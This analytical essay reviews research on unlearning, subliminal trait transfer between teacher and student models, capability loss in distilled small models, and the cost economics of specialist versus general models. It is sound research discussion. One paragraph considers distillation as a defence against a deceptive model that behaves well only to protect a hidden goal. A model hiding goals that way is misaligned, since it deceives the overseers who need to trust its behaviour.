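Retraining a model to test what remains can teach it a skill afresh. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) therefore uses retraining text that covers a subject but omits the answers to the test questions. If the model's accuracy on those questions recovers anyway, the information was probably still in the model. In tests on 18 subjects, with two unlearning methods, average accuracy had levelled off by the second pass through the text.

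### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits from its teacher that don't seem to be in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced it. The researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and fine-tune a student on the rest. After fine-tuning, the student is much more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

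Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student having the same starting weights. Suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by Δ. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs on any input differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs change with each weight. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. Training the student to imitate the teacher on any data, even lists of numbers, therefore tends to move the student's weights in the direction of the change that gave the teacher the trait. The calculation doesn't guarantee this if the student starts from different weights.

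Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. One student named the wolf in up to 50.4 percent of its answers, compared with 8.9 percent before training, when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training examples. Without those instructions, it did so in about 13 percent. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did produce the effect while training all the weights. They also tested whether a shared starting point is necessary. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The first four rows below cover Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

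| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row has many more such students than chance would produce, so the effect doesn't require a shared starting point, though having one makes it far stronger. The small gains in the lower rows are easy to miss, which may be why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction.

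When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its number lists, preferences passed between different models about as readily as between copies of the same one. Much of this transfer came from the probabilities that the teacher gave to animal names, even in text that mentioned no animals, and it fell sharply when Tang and colleagues removed those names from the loss. The students that learned to recognize a 3 without seeing one had benefited from similar information in their teacher's probabilities.

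The effect also depended on how long the student had trained. Students that had completed only 2,000 of 143,000 pretraining steps picked up almost nothing from well-trained teachers, but by 4,000 steps they were susceptible. A student that starts with random weights may therefore be safe from the effect at first, but not once it has trained long enough to be useful.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns mild preferences, such as a liking for owls, which is much less to pass on than knowledge of Korean. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which capabilities also passed between models, including the ability to predict the outputs of a small random network. But in Lee and colleagues' experiments, the students with random weights showed little sign of having learned their teachers' hidden Korean.

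Lee's essay also suggests using distillation against deceptive models. If a model behaves well only to protect a hidden goal, a student with fresh weights might learn just "what the teacher is pretending to be". This suggestion rests partly on the claim that traits cannot pass between models with different starting weights, which Tang and colleagues' results contradict. Their number-list experiments do support the weaker claim that different starting weights greatly reduce the transfer. But Lee and colleagues trained their students on probabilities, and Tang and colleagues' experiments with the teacher's probabilities don't support even the weaker claim.

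## Do small distilled models lose general reasoning?

Small distilled models often score badly outside their specialty. If that meant they couldn't reason there, a company could make a service narrow just by distilling a large model into a small one. But the low scores can have three different causes, and many studies don't separate them.

A distilled model may lack general reasoning because it is too small, because its training data was too narrow, or because training overwrote a skill it already had. Suppose a company distils a model for insurance letters, and the model can't solve logic puzzles. If size is the cause, a larger model would solve them after the same training. If narrow data is the cause, the same model would learn to solve them from a mixture of letters and puzzles. If overwriting is the cause, the model could solve them before it was trained on letters, and gentler training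 on the letters would have preserved the skill.

Size limits a small model however its developers train it. By contrast, the developers choose the data and the training method, and they can change both without adding a single parameter. ("Overwritten" here also covers skills that training has only suppressed, since few of these studies ran a relearning test.)

### Arithmetic at the cost of everything else

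A common view in the early 2020s was that only models with more than about 100 billion parameters could improve their answers by reasoning in writing. *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng et al., 2023) showed that much smaller models could learn to do this for one kind of problem. The teacher model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, wrote 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 school word problems from GSM8K. The researchers kept the roughly 130,000 correct solutions and trained four sizes of FlanT5, a general model from Google, to match the teacher's probabilities on them.

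The math scores come from four sets of school problems, and the general ability scores come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tests on subjects such as dates and cause and effect. Each cell gives the average score before and after training.

| Parameters | Math | General, answering directly | General, reasoning in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 4.5% → 19.6% | 24.2% → 3.1% | 25.9% → 0.1% |
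| 760 million | 9.2% → 25.7% | 30.3% → 6.5% | 30.9% → 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 19.0% → 29.2% | 39.9% → 3.2% | 35.8% → 0% |
| 11 billion | 36.0% → 40.8% | 47.4% → 19.6% | 41.8% → 0% |

Fu and colleagues explained the losses by saying that a small model has limited capacity and must give up general ability to become good at math. But some of their results fit the other two causes better. The largest model gained the least at math, yet it lost all of its general written reasoning, just as the 3-billion-parameter model did. The general scores also fell sharply within the first 10,000 to 20,000 training examples, while the math scores rose gradually. If limited capacity had forced the models to trade general ability for math, the two scores should have changed together.

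The scores near zero are also suspicious, because BIG-Bench Hard includes yes-or-no questions, and a model that guesses on those gets about half of them right. The trained models had probably stopped answering in the expected form, which can happen even if a model can still reason.

All the training data was arithmetic, so the experiment couldn't show whether a broader mixture would have preserved the other skills. One comparison suggests it might have. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on bare questions gradually lost its ability to learn from examples in its prompt. When the only change was to put worked examples before the training questions, the model kept that ability and could also answer bare questions.

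### The same math problems, two ways of training

Training models to imitate a strong model's written reasoning became much more popular in 2025, after DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on text from its R1 model. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a dozen open projects that adopted the method.

To find out whether better math carries over to other tasks, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 open reasoning models on a wide range of subjects. They summarized each model with an index:

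transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on math tests)

A model that improved by 50 percent on math and got 10 percent worse elsewhere would have an index of −20. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had a higher index than models trained by imitation, which often had a negative index on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation.

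Those models differed in many ways besides their training method, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one general 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same math problems. Some copies learned to imitate correct solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter teacher model, either with or without long reasoning. Another copy made its own attempts and received a reward for correct answers. Each figure below is the average of four tests.

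| Model | Math | Other reasoning | Everyday tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitation, long reasoning | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Imitation, no long reasoning | 32.2% | 44.1% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

Every copy had the same number of parameters and was trained only on math problems, so neither size nor the narrow set of problems can explain why imitation more than halved the everyday score in one case while reinforcement learning raised it. The most likely cause is that imitation overwrites what the model had already learned. It pushes the model towards wording from another source, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time. On a test of following explicit instructions, the score fell from 69.2 to 42.3 percent after imitation of long reasoning but was 70.0 percent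 after reinforcement learning.

Imitation seems to have improved reasoning outside math, with nearly all of the gain coming from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 68.6 percent. Without that test, the average for other reasoning rose from 36.6 to 37.5 percent with long reasoning. The programming score fell from 29.7 to 21.9 percent.

Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning shifted the models' internal values least. The size of the shift doesn't fully account for the losses. On everyday tasks, it was almost the same for imitation of long reasoning (38.2) and reinforcement learning (36.9), but the score fell by 25 points with imitation and rose by 8 with reinforcement learning.

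### Getting general skills back

If overwriting causes a loss, developers should be able to reverse it without making the model larger. Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* with a 4-billion-parameter model trained on role-playing and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medicine.

Their method gives the specialist two teachers of its own size. One is a frozen copy of the specialist, and the other is a general model. The student writes an answer to each prompt, and the teacher for that kind of prompt then scores every token:

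A = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 40 percent and the student gives it 20 percent, A is positive and training makes the token more likely. The method also skips many updates that the teacher's probabilities don't support. For example, the student may give a good token a slightly higher probability than the teacher does, and the plain formula would then make that token less likely.

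The general score below is the average of 13 tests, including math, programming, logic and writing.

| Stage | Role-play model, general | Role-play model, role-play | Medical model, general | Medical model, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 56.9 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 56.5 |
| After specialist training | 41.1 | 41.1 | 50.0 | 61.0 |
| After recovery | 54.4 | 45.0 | 55.9 | 61.0 |

The recovery method used about 10,000 general prompts to restore 84 percent of the general ability the role-play model had lost and 62 percent of what the medical model had lost. Both models kept their specialized abilities. A simpler version of the method, with the same number of sampled answers, brought the role-play model's general score back to 53.3, so most of the recovery didn't depend on the extra filtering.

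Some skills recovered more fully than others. On logic puzzles, the role-play model's score fell from 79.5 to 31.5 percent, then recovered to 76.2. On a test of open-ended requests, it fell from 51.2 to 7.0 and recovered only to 29.4. The experiment shows that a 4-billion-parameter model can have both role-playing skill and most of its original general ability, but not whether the recovered skills had survived in the weights or the general teacher taught them again.

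### What students pick up from specialists

A company may also distil from a teacher that is already a specialist. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of the data from the effect of overwriting. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on questions and answers from chemistry, physics or translation. They changed all the weights in some copies, and changed only selected layers or used LoRA in others. Each specialist then generated written reasoning for questions from its field, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on that text.

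All the models had 8 billion parameters. Within each subject, the students also had the same starting weights, training settings and amount of text, so any difference between them had to come from the text their teachers generated. The table gives average scores on five unrelated tests of math, programming and reasoning. The original model averaged 42.2 percent.

| Subject | Specialist, all weights changed | Its student | Specialist, selected layers changed | Its student |
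|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 33.6% | 25.2% | 44.0% | 42.1% |
| Physics | 16.3% | 14.1% | 38.5% | 40.8% |
| Translation | 6.9% | 15.1% | 39.1% | 41.2% |

The specialists in each subject learned from the same questions, so they differed because of how much the training overwrote. The students picked up a similar balance of special and general skill from the text alone. Across 27 pairs of scores, the rank correlation between specialists and students was 0.957. Part of that correlation arose because some tests were easier for every model, but the match was still unlikely to be chance in a stricter statistical test that compared models within each subject (p = 0.0093).

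A small distilled model may lose general reasoning because the text it copies from a specialist model gives it little practice at reasoning. The original model wrote about 2,500 words of reasoning per chemistry question. The chemistry specialist trained by changing all its weights produced a properly formed passage of reasoning only 8.9 percent of the time, and those passages averaged 233 words.

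Losing general skill did help on chemistry tasks, where the student of the heavily changed specialist scored 40.6 percent, compared with 29.5 percent for the student of the lightly changed one. But in physics and translation, the students with better general skills were also slightly better at the task itself.

Tu and colleagues also adjusted the balance by penalizing a student model for drifting from the original model. A stronger penalty raised the translation student's score on unrelated tests from 0.5 to 43.7 percent. It raised the chemistry student's score on unrelated tests from 28.6 to 36.2 percent, but lowered its chemistry score from 37.6 to 24.7 percent.

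### Narrow and broad training text

Narrow training text can also affect how a small model writes in the same language when the task changes. Paudel, Ginn and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality*, studied this in draft models, which help a large model to write faster. A draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps those that fit its own probabilities. The chance that it accepts a token is

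acceptance rate = 1 − ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

averaged over positions in the text, where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the large model and the draft model give to token x. If the large model gives two words 70 and 30 percent and the draft gives them 50 percent each, the acceptance rate is 80 percent.

The researchers trained draft models with about a billion parameters to imitate larger models' translations from English into 13 languages. Acceptance rates rose for translation in every language but fell for short stories in many of them. The lower rates mean that the draft models agreed less with the large models on stories, but nobody scored the stories, so it is unclear whether they were worse.

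Translation quality improved, sometimes by a lot. In Nepali, one draft model with 0.8 billion parameters went from 5.0 to 35.4 on a 100-point scale, close to the 41.3 of the 9-billion-parameter model it was trained to imitate. This supports Drexler's view that a much smaller system can come close to a large one on a bounded task. Training on general text instead gave mixed results for both translation and stories. That text was often narrow too, since much of the writing available in rare languages is material such as Bible translations and children's stories.

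When the text is broad and the student starts with random weights, distillation tends to improve general ability. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained students on educational web text with a mixture of two goals:

loss = (1 − α) × (loss on the actual next token) + α × (divergence from the teacher's probabilities)

The value α sets how much the student learns from the teacher. At α = 0 training is ordinary, and at α = 1 the student learns only from the teacher. The researchers trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using 24 teachers in turn, and compared each result with ordinary training on the same text.

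The best teachers lowered the student's perplexity on text from the same source by 4.3 percent. On 11 other collections, including computer code, court judgments and medical papers, the best improvement was 8.9 percent. Accuracy on 15 tests of knowledge and reasoning rose by up to 4.3 percent in relative terms. A teacher with 3.8 billion parameters also improved students with only 0.7 billion, by 2.6, 5.4 and 2.7 percent on these three measures.

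These gains are modest. The larger student answered only about 40 percent of the test questions correctly after ordinary training, so a relative gain of 4.3 percent is less than two percentage points. Lu and Liu also picked the best α separately for each kind of test, so their results are slightly better than a single model would achieve. Still, distillation helped more with unfamiliar text than with familiar text, so it doesn't inherently make small models narrow.

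### Where size does matter

Very small models sometimes fail to benefit from training that helps slightly larger ones. In *SOD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models to solve math, science and programming problems using a tool that runs Python code. The 4-billion-parameter teacher averaged 61.6 percent on four tests. The table gives the students' averages.

| Training | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
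|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Imitating worked examples | 9.0% | 25.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.3% | 25.4% |
| Teacher scores the student's own answers | 20.0% | 36.3% |
| The same, with unreliable steps weighted less | 24.2% | 43.0% |

Imitation and reinforcement learning each raised the larger student model's average by more than eight points but slightly lowered the smaller student's. Both students had the same data and training methods, so size is the most likely reason for the difference. But a better method doubled the smaller student's original score, so much of its earlier failure to improve came from the training methods.

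The better method, SOD, deals with errors that build up. A small student often makes a mistake when it uses the tool, and the wrong result becomes part of the text it is working from. The teacher would rarely produce such text itself, so its guidance becomes less reliable. SOD measures the average gap d between the student's and the teacher's log probabilities at each step and weights step k by about d₁/dₖ. If the gap grows from 0.2 at the first step to 1.0 at the fourth, the fourth step counts a fifth as much as the first.

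This also explains why the smallest student did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with the 4-billion-parameter one when every step had equal weight. With SOD's weights, the student did better with the larger teacher. The harm came from a mismatch between student and teacher, which a change of method could correct without adding parameters to the student.

Lu and Liu found a similar mismatch when they distilled models from scratch. A teacher with 1.7 billion parameters improved their main student's test accuracy by 4.3 percent, while one with 8 billion parameters improved it by only 2.8 percent. Both teachers were trained on 300 billion tokens.

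A small model's earlier training also affects how well it learns from a teacher. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small models had more trouble learning from long reasoning, or from a large teacher's reasoning, if they had not already been trained to follow instructions. Models that already specialized in math usually had less trouble. The paper suggests that limited knowledge of a subject may stop a small model from following a strong teacher's reasoning, so some failures that seem due to limited capacity may come from gaps in earlier training.

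Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stratos*, make the stronger claim that models below a certain size can't benefit from detailed reasoning at all. When they added an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning to the prompts of smaller models, GSM8K scores rose by only 3.4 points for a 1-billion-parameter model and 2.0 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 29.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model.

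However, the 3-billion-parameter model started at 30.0 percent, well below the smallest model's 40.8 percent, so something other than size probably lowered its score. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also improved from 55.3 to 64.7 percent when the researchers trained it on a teacher's reasoning instead of only showing it examples of reasoning. Only the smallest model got worse after that training, falling from 40.8 to 35.5 percent, and reinforcement learning raised its score to 45.8 percent. These results don't establish a fixed minimum size.

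There is better evidence that size limits how much a model can know. Paudel and colleagues found that small and large models tended to disagree more in languages with less text online. In every language tested, draft models with 2 and 4 billion parameters agreed with the large model more often than the smallest draft model did.

The results are similar on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions with four possible answers each, where guessing would score 25 percent. After training with SOD, the 0.6-billion-parameter student still scored only 22.2 percent, although its training problems had included science. The same training raised its score on the AIME 2025 math competition from 12.8 to 26.1 percent. Guessing is almost useless on AIME because the answers are whole numbers up to 999. The 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 38.7 percent on GPQA-Diamond. These results fit Jin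 and colleagues' finding that smaller models lose facts first.

### How far the size limit has fallen

Results on GSM8K show how much smaller a capable model can now be. Fu and colleagues list scores for large models from 2022, and Dai and colleagues tested small models from 2024 after distillation.

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (2022) | 137 billion | 14.8% |
| PaLM (2022) | 60 billion | 29.9% |
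| code-davinci-002 (2022) | at least 175 billion | 63.1% |
| Qwen-2.5, distilled | 1.5 billion | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.2, distilled | 3 billion | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1, distilled | 8 billion | 78.8% |

A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters therefore slightly outscored a model more than a hundred times larger from about two years earlier. Jiang and colleagues' model of the same size reached 83.4 percent in 2025. The comparison somewhat favors the newer models, because GSM8K has been public since 2021 and developers have since trained models on many similar problems. The large models of 2022 were given only a few examples in their prompts. GSM8K also tests only school arithmetic, which is one kind of reasoning.

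Harder and broader tests suggest that the limit has fallen for general reasoning too. Before Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for role-playing, it scored 61.5 percent on GPQA-Diamond, 79.5 percent on logic puzzles and 83.2 percent on following instructions. Yan and colleagues distilled a 120-billion-parameter teacher into the same small model, using 448,000 examples from math, programming, science and complex instructions. Their student scored 68.4 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 83.3 percent on AIME 2025, where Liu and colleagues had measured 45.2 percent for the original. It also outperformed some models with 32 billion parameters. The two teams may have tested the models differently, but the student clearly became good at math without losing its ability to answer difficult science questions.

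Tu and colleagues' results allow the most direct comparison between the loss from size and the loss from training. On their five unrelated tests, the general Qwen3 models with 32, 14 and 8 billion parameters scored 51.2, 49.0 and 42.2 percent, so the smallest scored 9 points lower than the largest. Training all of the smallest model's weights on physics lowered its score by another 26 points, while changing only selected layers kept that second loss below 4 points.

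At around 4 to 8 billion parameters, choices about data and training cause most of the loss of general ability in specialist models. Below about a billion parameters, size matters much more. With the same teacher and the best training method that Zhong and colleagues tried, the 0.6-billion-parameter student still scored 19 points lower than the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Nearly all of this recent evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen models, and the exact sizes may differ for other model families.

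A company can't rely on a small parameter count to make a service narrow. A 4-billion-parameter model now has enough capacity for competition math, difficult science and role-playing. A 0.6-billion-parameter model has much less, but better training methods have already doubled the performance of one such model. A small model that is fine-tuned cheaply on a single task may well lose general skills, but Liu and colleagues restored most of them in their role-play model with a few hundred training updates.

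## Do costs lead companies to deploy narrow models or cheap general ones?

Costs also affect which models companies choose after training. If narrow models are the cheapest way to do a job, companies could keep services narrow by choosing them, even though training does little to remove surplus skills.

An insurer that wants to automate its replies to letters can build a specialist model, usually by fine-tuning a small one, or pay to use another company's general model. The specialist has a fixed cost F for collecting examples, training and testing, but each query is cheaper. The general model's developer spreads its training costs over all its customers, so the insurer pays only for what it uses. If a query costs g with the general model and s with the specialist, the specialist becomes cheaper overall after F/(g − s) queries.

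### A break-even example

Suppose, using invented prices, that a narrow model costs $50,000 to build and cuts the cost per query from $0.002 to $0.0002. It saves $0.0018 per query, so it pays for itself after about 28 million queries. At one query per letter, an insurer with 100,000 letters a day would reach that number in about nine months, while one with 1,000 letters a day would need 76 years.

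The insurer also has to pay someone to check the specialist model's answers and retrain the model when the insurer's policies change. If that costs $2,000 a month, the insurer has to answer about 1.1 million letters a month before it saves any money.

Training a specialist from scratch takes far more use to justify. DatologyAI's researchers estimated that their small specialist would need a trillion tokens of use, or a billion queries of 1,000 tokens each.

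### When the general model keeps getting cheaper

The example assumes that the general model's price stays at $0.002, which is unlikely. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes work by the research group Epoch AI on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of math, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on GPQA-Diamond cost about $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna, also a general model.

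At that rate, a general model as good as the one in the example would cost about $0.00015 per query a year later, less than the specialist. The insurer with 100,000 letters a day would have saved only about $19,000 by the time the general model became cheaper, so it would never recover its $50,000 unless it also rebuilt the specialist.

But Roodman and Bye found that the fall in costs slows from about 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Answering routine letters probably doesn't need the newest abilities, so the slower rate may be a better guide to how fast its cost will fall.

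Other ways of measuring prices give very different results. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of price declines ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a price index that adjusts for the quality of the models on sale. Its September 2026 version put the fall in prices per token at about 52 percent a year, but leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimate considerably.

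Zhu also found no clear evidence that the price of a completed task has fallen, because newer models write more reasoning. If a model costs half as much per token but uses twice as many tokens, the buyer saves nothing. This matters less for a service that gives short answers without reasoning first.

The table below applies some of these rates to the invented example. It assumes the general model's price falls smoothly while the specialist's stays at $0.0002, and leaves out maintenance. The last column shows how many queries a day the insurer would need to recover its $50,000 before the general model became cheaper.

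| Yearly fall in the general model's price | Price after one year | Time until it matches the specialist | Queries needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.002 | Never | Any number, given enough time |
| 52 percent | $0.00096 | 3.2 years | 75,000 |
| 4.7-fold | $0.00043 | 18 months | 158,000 |
| 13-fold | $0.00015 | 11 months | 262,000 |
| 75-fold | $0.00003 | 6 months | 442,000 |

The insurer could rebuild its specialist on a newer small model, but the savings would be smaller the second time. If both prices had fallen 13-fold, the specialist would still be ten times cheaper, but it would save only about $0.00014 per query, so recovering another $50,000 would take about 360 million queries. Rebuilding should cost less than building, since the insurer already has its examples and tests. If it cost $5,000, it would break even after about 36 million queries.

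One reader of Roodman and Bye's essay objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the price decline. If those subsidies ended, specialized models would look like a better investment.

### The case for small specialists

The best-known argument for small models concerns agents, programs that use a language model, and often other software, to carry out a task in several steps. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argued that small models are good enough for most of these steps and much cheaper. They work at NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, and several of the models and software tools they cite as evidence are NVIDIA's.

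"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" calls a model small if it fits on an ordinary consumer device and responds quickly enough for one user. In 2025, that included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The paper estimates that running a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

Their argument has much in common with Drexler's. An agent's developers write long instructions that confine a general model to a small part of what it can do, such as filling in a form in one exact format. Belcak and colleagues think a small model fine-tuned for those instructions would be enough. The agent produces the training data as it works. Developers can record its requests and the model's answers, remove private information, and sort the requests into recurring tasks. They can then fine-tune a small model for each task,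 usually with 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

The researchers examined what three open-source agents use their language models for and estimated what share of the queries small specialized models could handle. Their estimates were about 60 percent for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40 percent for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70 percent for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They based these figures on the kinds of query involved, not on tests of the agents running on small models.

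Even if the estimates are right, the total savings are much smaller than the savings on each query that moves to a cheaper model. Suppose every MetaGPT query costs the same and 60 percent of them move to a model that is 30 times cheaper. The bill falls by 58 percent, because the other 40 percent still go to the large model. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, since queries that need a large model tend to be longer.

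Belcak and colleagues also answer several objections, including that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better, even on a narrow task. They reply that fine-tuning can close the gap, that small models can reason for longer on the same budget, and that agents break problems into steps too simple to need deep understanding. The last reply is less convincing for a service like the insurer's, where a single letter can raise an unusual legal question that nobody has made into a separate step in advance.

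They take the objection about economies of scale more seriously and say the question is unresolved. A specialist model's server is hard to keep busy. Suppose the $0.0002 in the earlier example comes from renting a processor for $2 an hour and running 10,000 queries an hour on it. If only 500 arrive, each one costs $0.004, twice the general model's original price. A company that sells a general model can keep its machines busy with requests about recipes, contracts and computer code from thousands of customers, some of whom will be awake at any hour.

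A later survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), agrees with Belcak and colleagues. It recommends small models as the default for most agents and large ones as a fallback for the hardest cases.

The small models that Belcak and colleagues recommend as starting points are general, not narrow in Drexler's sense. Their examples include Microsoft's Phi-3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, which the paper praises for skills such as programming and following instructions. The paper also suggests fine-tuning them with LoRA, so each model in an agent built this way would probably keep many skills its task doesn't need.

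### A small model that labels the news

In a more recent paper, *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter model into a specialist with 0.6 billion parameters. The small model reads a news article, writes a short summary and chooses five labels, such as whether the story is urgent. Many companies have similar work, including sorting support tickets and cataloguing products, but Chaganti is an independent researcher and tested the model on a laptop.

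The student trained on the teacher's answers to 401 articles. Three AI judges then checked each model's work on 93 new ones.

| Model | Summary checks passed | Labels matching the judges' | Seconds per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 8 billion parameters | 88.6% | 67.7% | 39 |
| Distilled student, 0.6 billion | 75.1% | 55.3% | 0.8 |
| Same small model, untrained, with examples in its prompt | 70.2% | 58.5% | 0.9 |
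| Same small model, untrained, no examples | 56.3% | 47.9% | 0.8 |

The student model cut the time for 500 articles from 5.4 hours to about 7 minutes. It also closed 58 percent of the gap in summary quality between the untrained small model and the teacher. But a few examples in the prompt improved labels slightly more than distillation did.

Specialization added almost no speed. The small model took less than a second per article before any training on the task, and distillation made it only slightly faster by teaching it to write shorter answers. The difference in size explains only part of the gain, since another 8-billion-parameter model, which didn't reason in writing first, needed only 4.7 seconds per article. A company that chose among these models for speed would therefore pick a small one, but not necessarily a narrow one.

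The specialized student model was least reliable on short articles, where it tended to invent details. On the 22 shortest, a small sample, the judges found its summaries faithful to the source 55 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the untrained model. Chaganti got better summaries overall by sending the short articles to the larger teacher model, which raised the score by 4.6 points but increased the time for 500 articles to about 82 minutes.

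### The case for cheap general models

Sellers of general models are under cost pressure too, and they have responded by offering cheaper general models. In July, *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, compared three versions of one OpenAI model on an index that combines the company's test results. Sol, the most expensive, scored 59. Terra scored 55 at about half Sol's cost per task, and Luna scored 51 at about a fifth.

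A buyer with an easy task can therefore save 80 percent by choosing a cheaper version, without collecting examples or training anything. The specialist in the invented example saves more, 90 percent, but the cheaper version has no fixed cost.

Newer low-cost models then replace older ones. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reported that in September, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task and scored one point below OpenAI's top model, GPT-6 Astra, which cost $3.26. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that by November, GPT-6.2 Sol had matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15 percent of its cost per task.

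GPT-6.2 Sol is cheaper than GPT-6.2 Astra but can still do a wide range of tasks. It scored 78 to Astra's 79 on a test of how well language models understand and plan physical tasks for robots, and it came third at building interactive 3D scenes, close behind Claude Fable 5.2. Few buyers need both of these skills along with physics and office work, but OpenAI sells them all in one product.

A new model can match its predecessor's overall score and still do worse on particular tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents, mainly because it dropped 14 points on one test, where it more often left important facts out of its answers. A company that relied on that skill would have got worse service from the newer model, but the loss was unrelated to which skills the company needed.

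Price is also an imperfect guide to size, since a mixture-of-experts model can store far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Downloadable models give more direct evidence because they have to fit on a known machine. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several broad measures, including science questions, general knowledge and user preferences. A service limited to such a card can therefore still use a general model roughly as capable as the leading models of a year earlier.

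### What companies run in practice

Companies rarely publish which models they use. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in regular use or on trial (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025).

Most teams used large general models. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 used proprietary models, and ten teams named versions of Claude or GPT that were among the best available at the time. About 70 percent of agents relied on written instructions to an existing model, without changing its weights.

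The teams said that the cost of running a model was negligible next to the cost of the experts it helped. One agent, for example, prepares requests for insurance approval that clinicians would otherwise write. If a request takes a clinician 20 minutes at $90 an hour, the clinician's time costs $30. A cheaper model that cuts the computing cost from 50 cents to 5 cents would save 45 cents per request, but having clinicians redo an extra 1.5 percent of requests would cancel that saving. In Drexler's formula, the weight on resources, λ, is very small for this service compared with the value of doing the task well.

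Pressure for speed was also limited. Two-thirds of the agents could take minutes or longer to respond because they worked in the background and were still much faster than a person.

Cost led some teams to use smaller or more specialized models. One team had too many queries to afford a proprietary model and already owned the processors, so it fine-tuned an open model to maintain computer infrastructure. Another used smaller models for simple steps and a powerful one for complex reasoning. In the survey, 59 percent of agents used more than one model, but cost was only one reason. Some teams needed a separate model for speech or chemistry, and others kept an old model because a newer one broke their system.

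These figures probably understate the use of specialists. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and they warn against reading the percentages as estimates for the whole industry. They also studied only agents, so the survey leaves out services like a spam filter or a fraud detector that checks millions of messages a day, for which a specialist is worth its cost. However, general models have become much cheaper since 2025, which weakens one of the main reasons to replace them.

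### Why sellers keep skills that most buyers don't use

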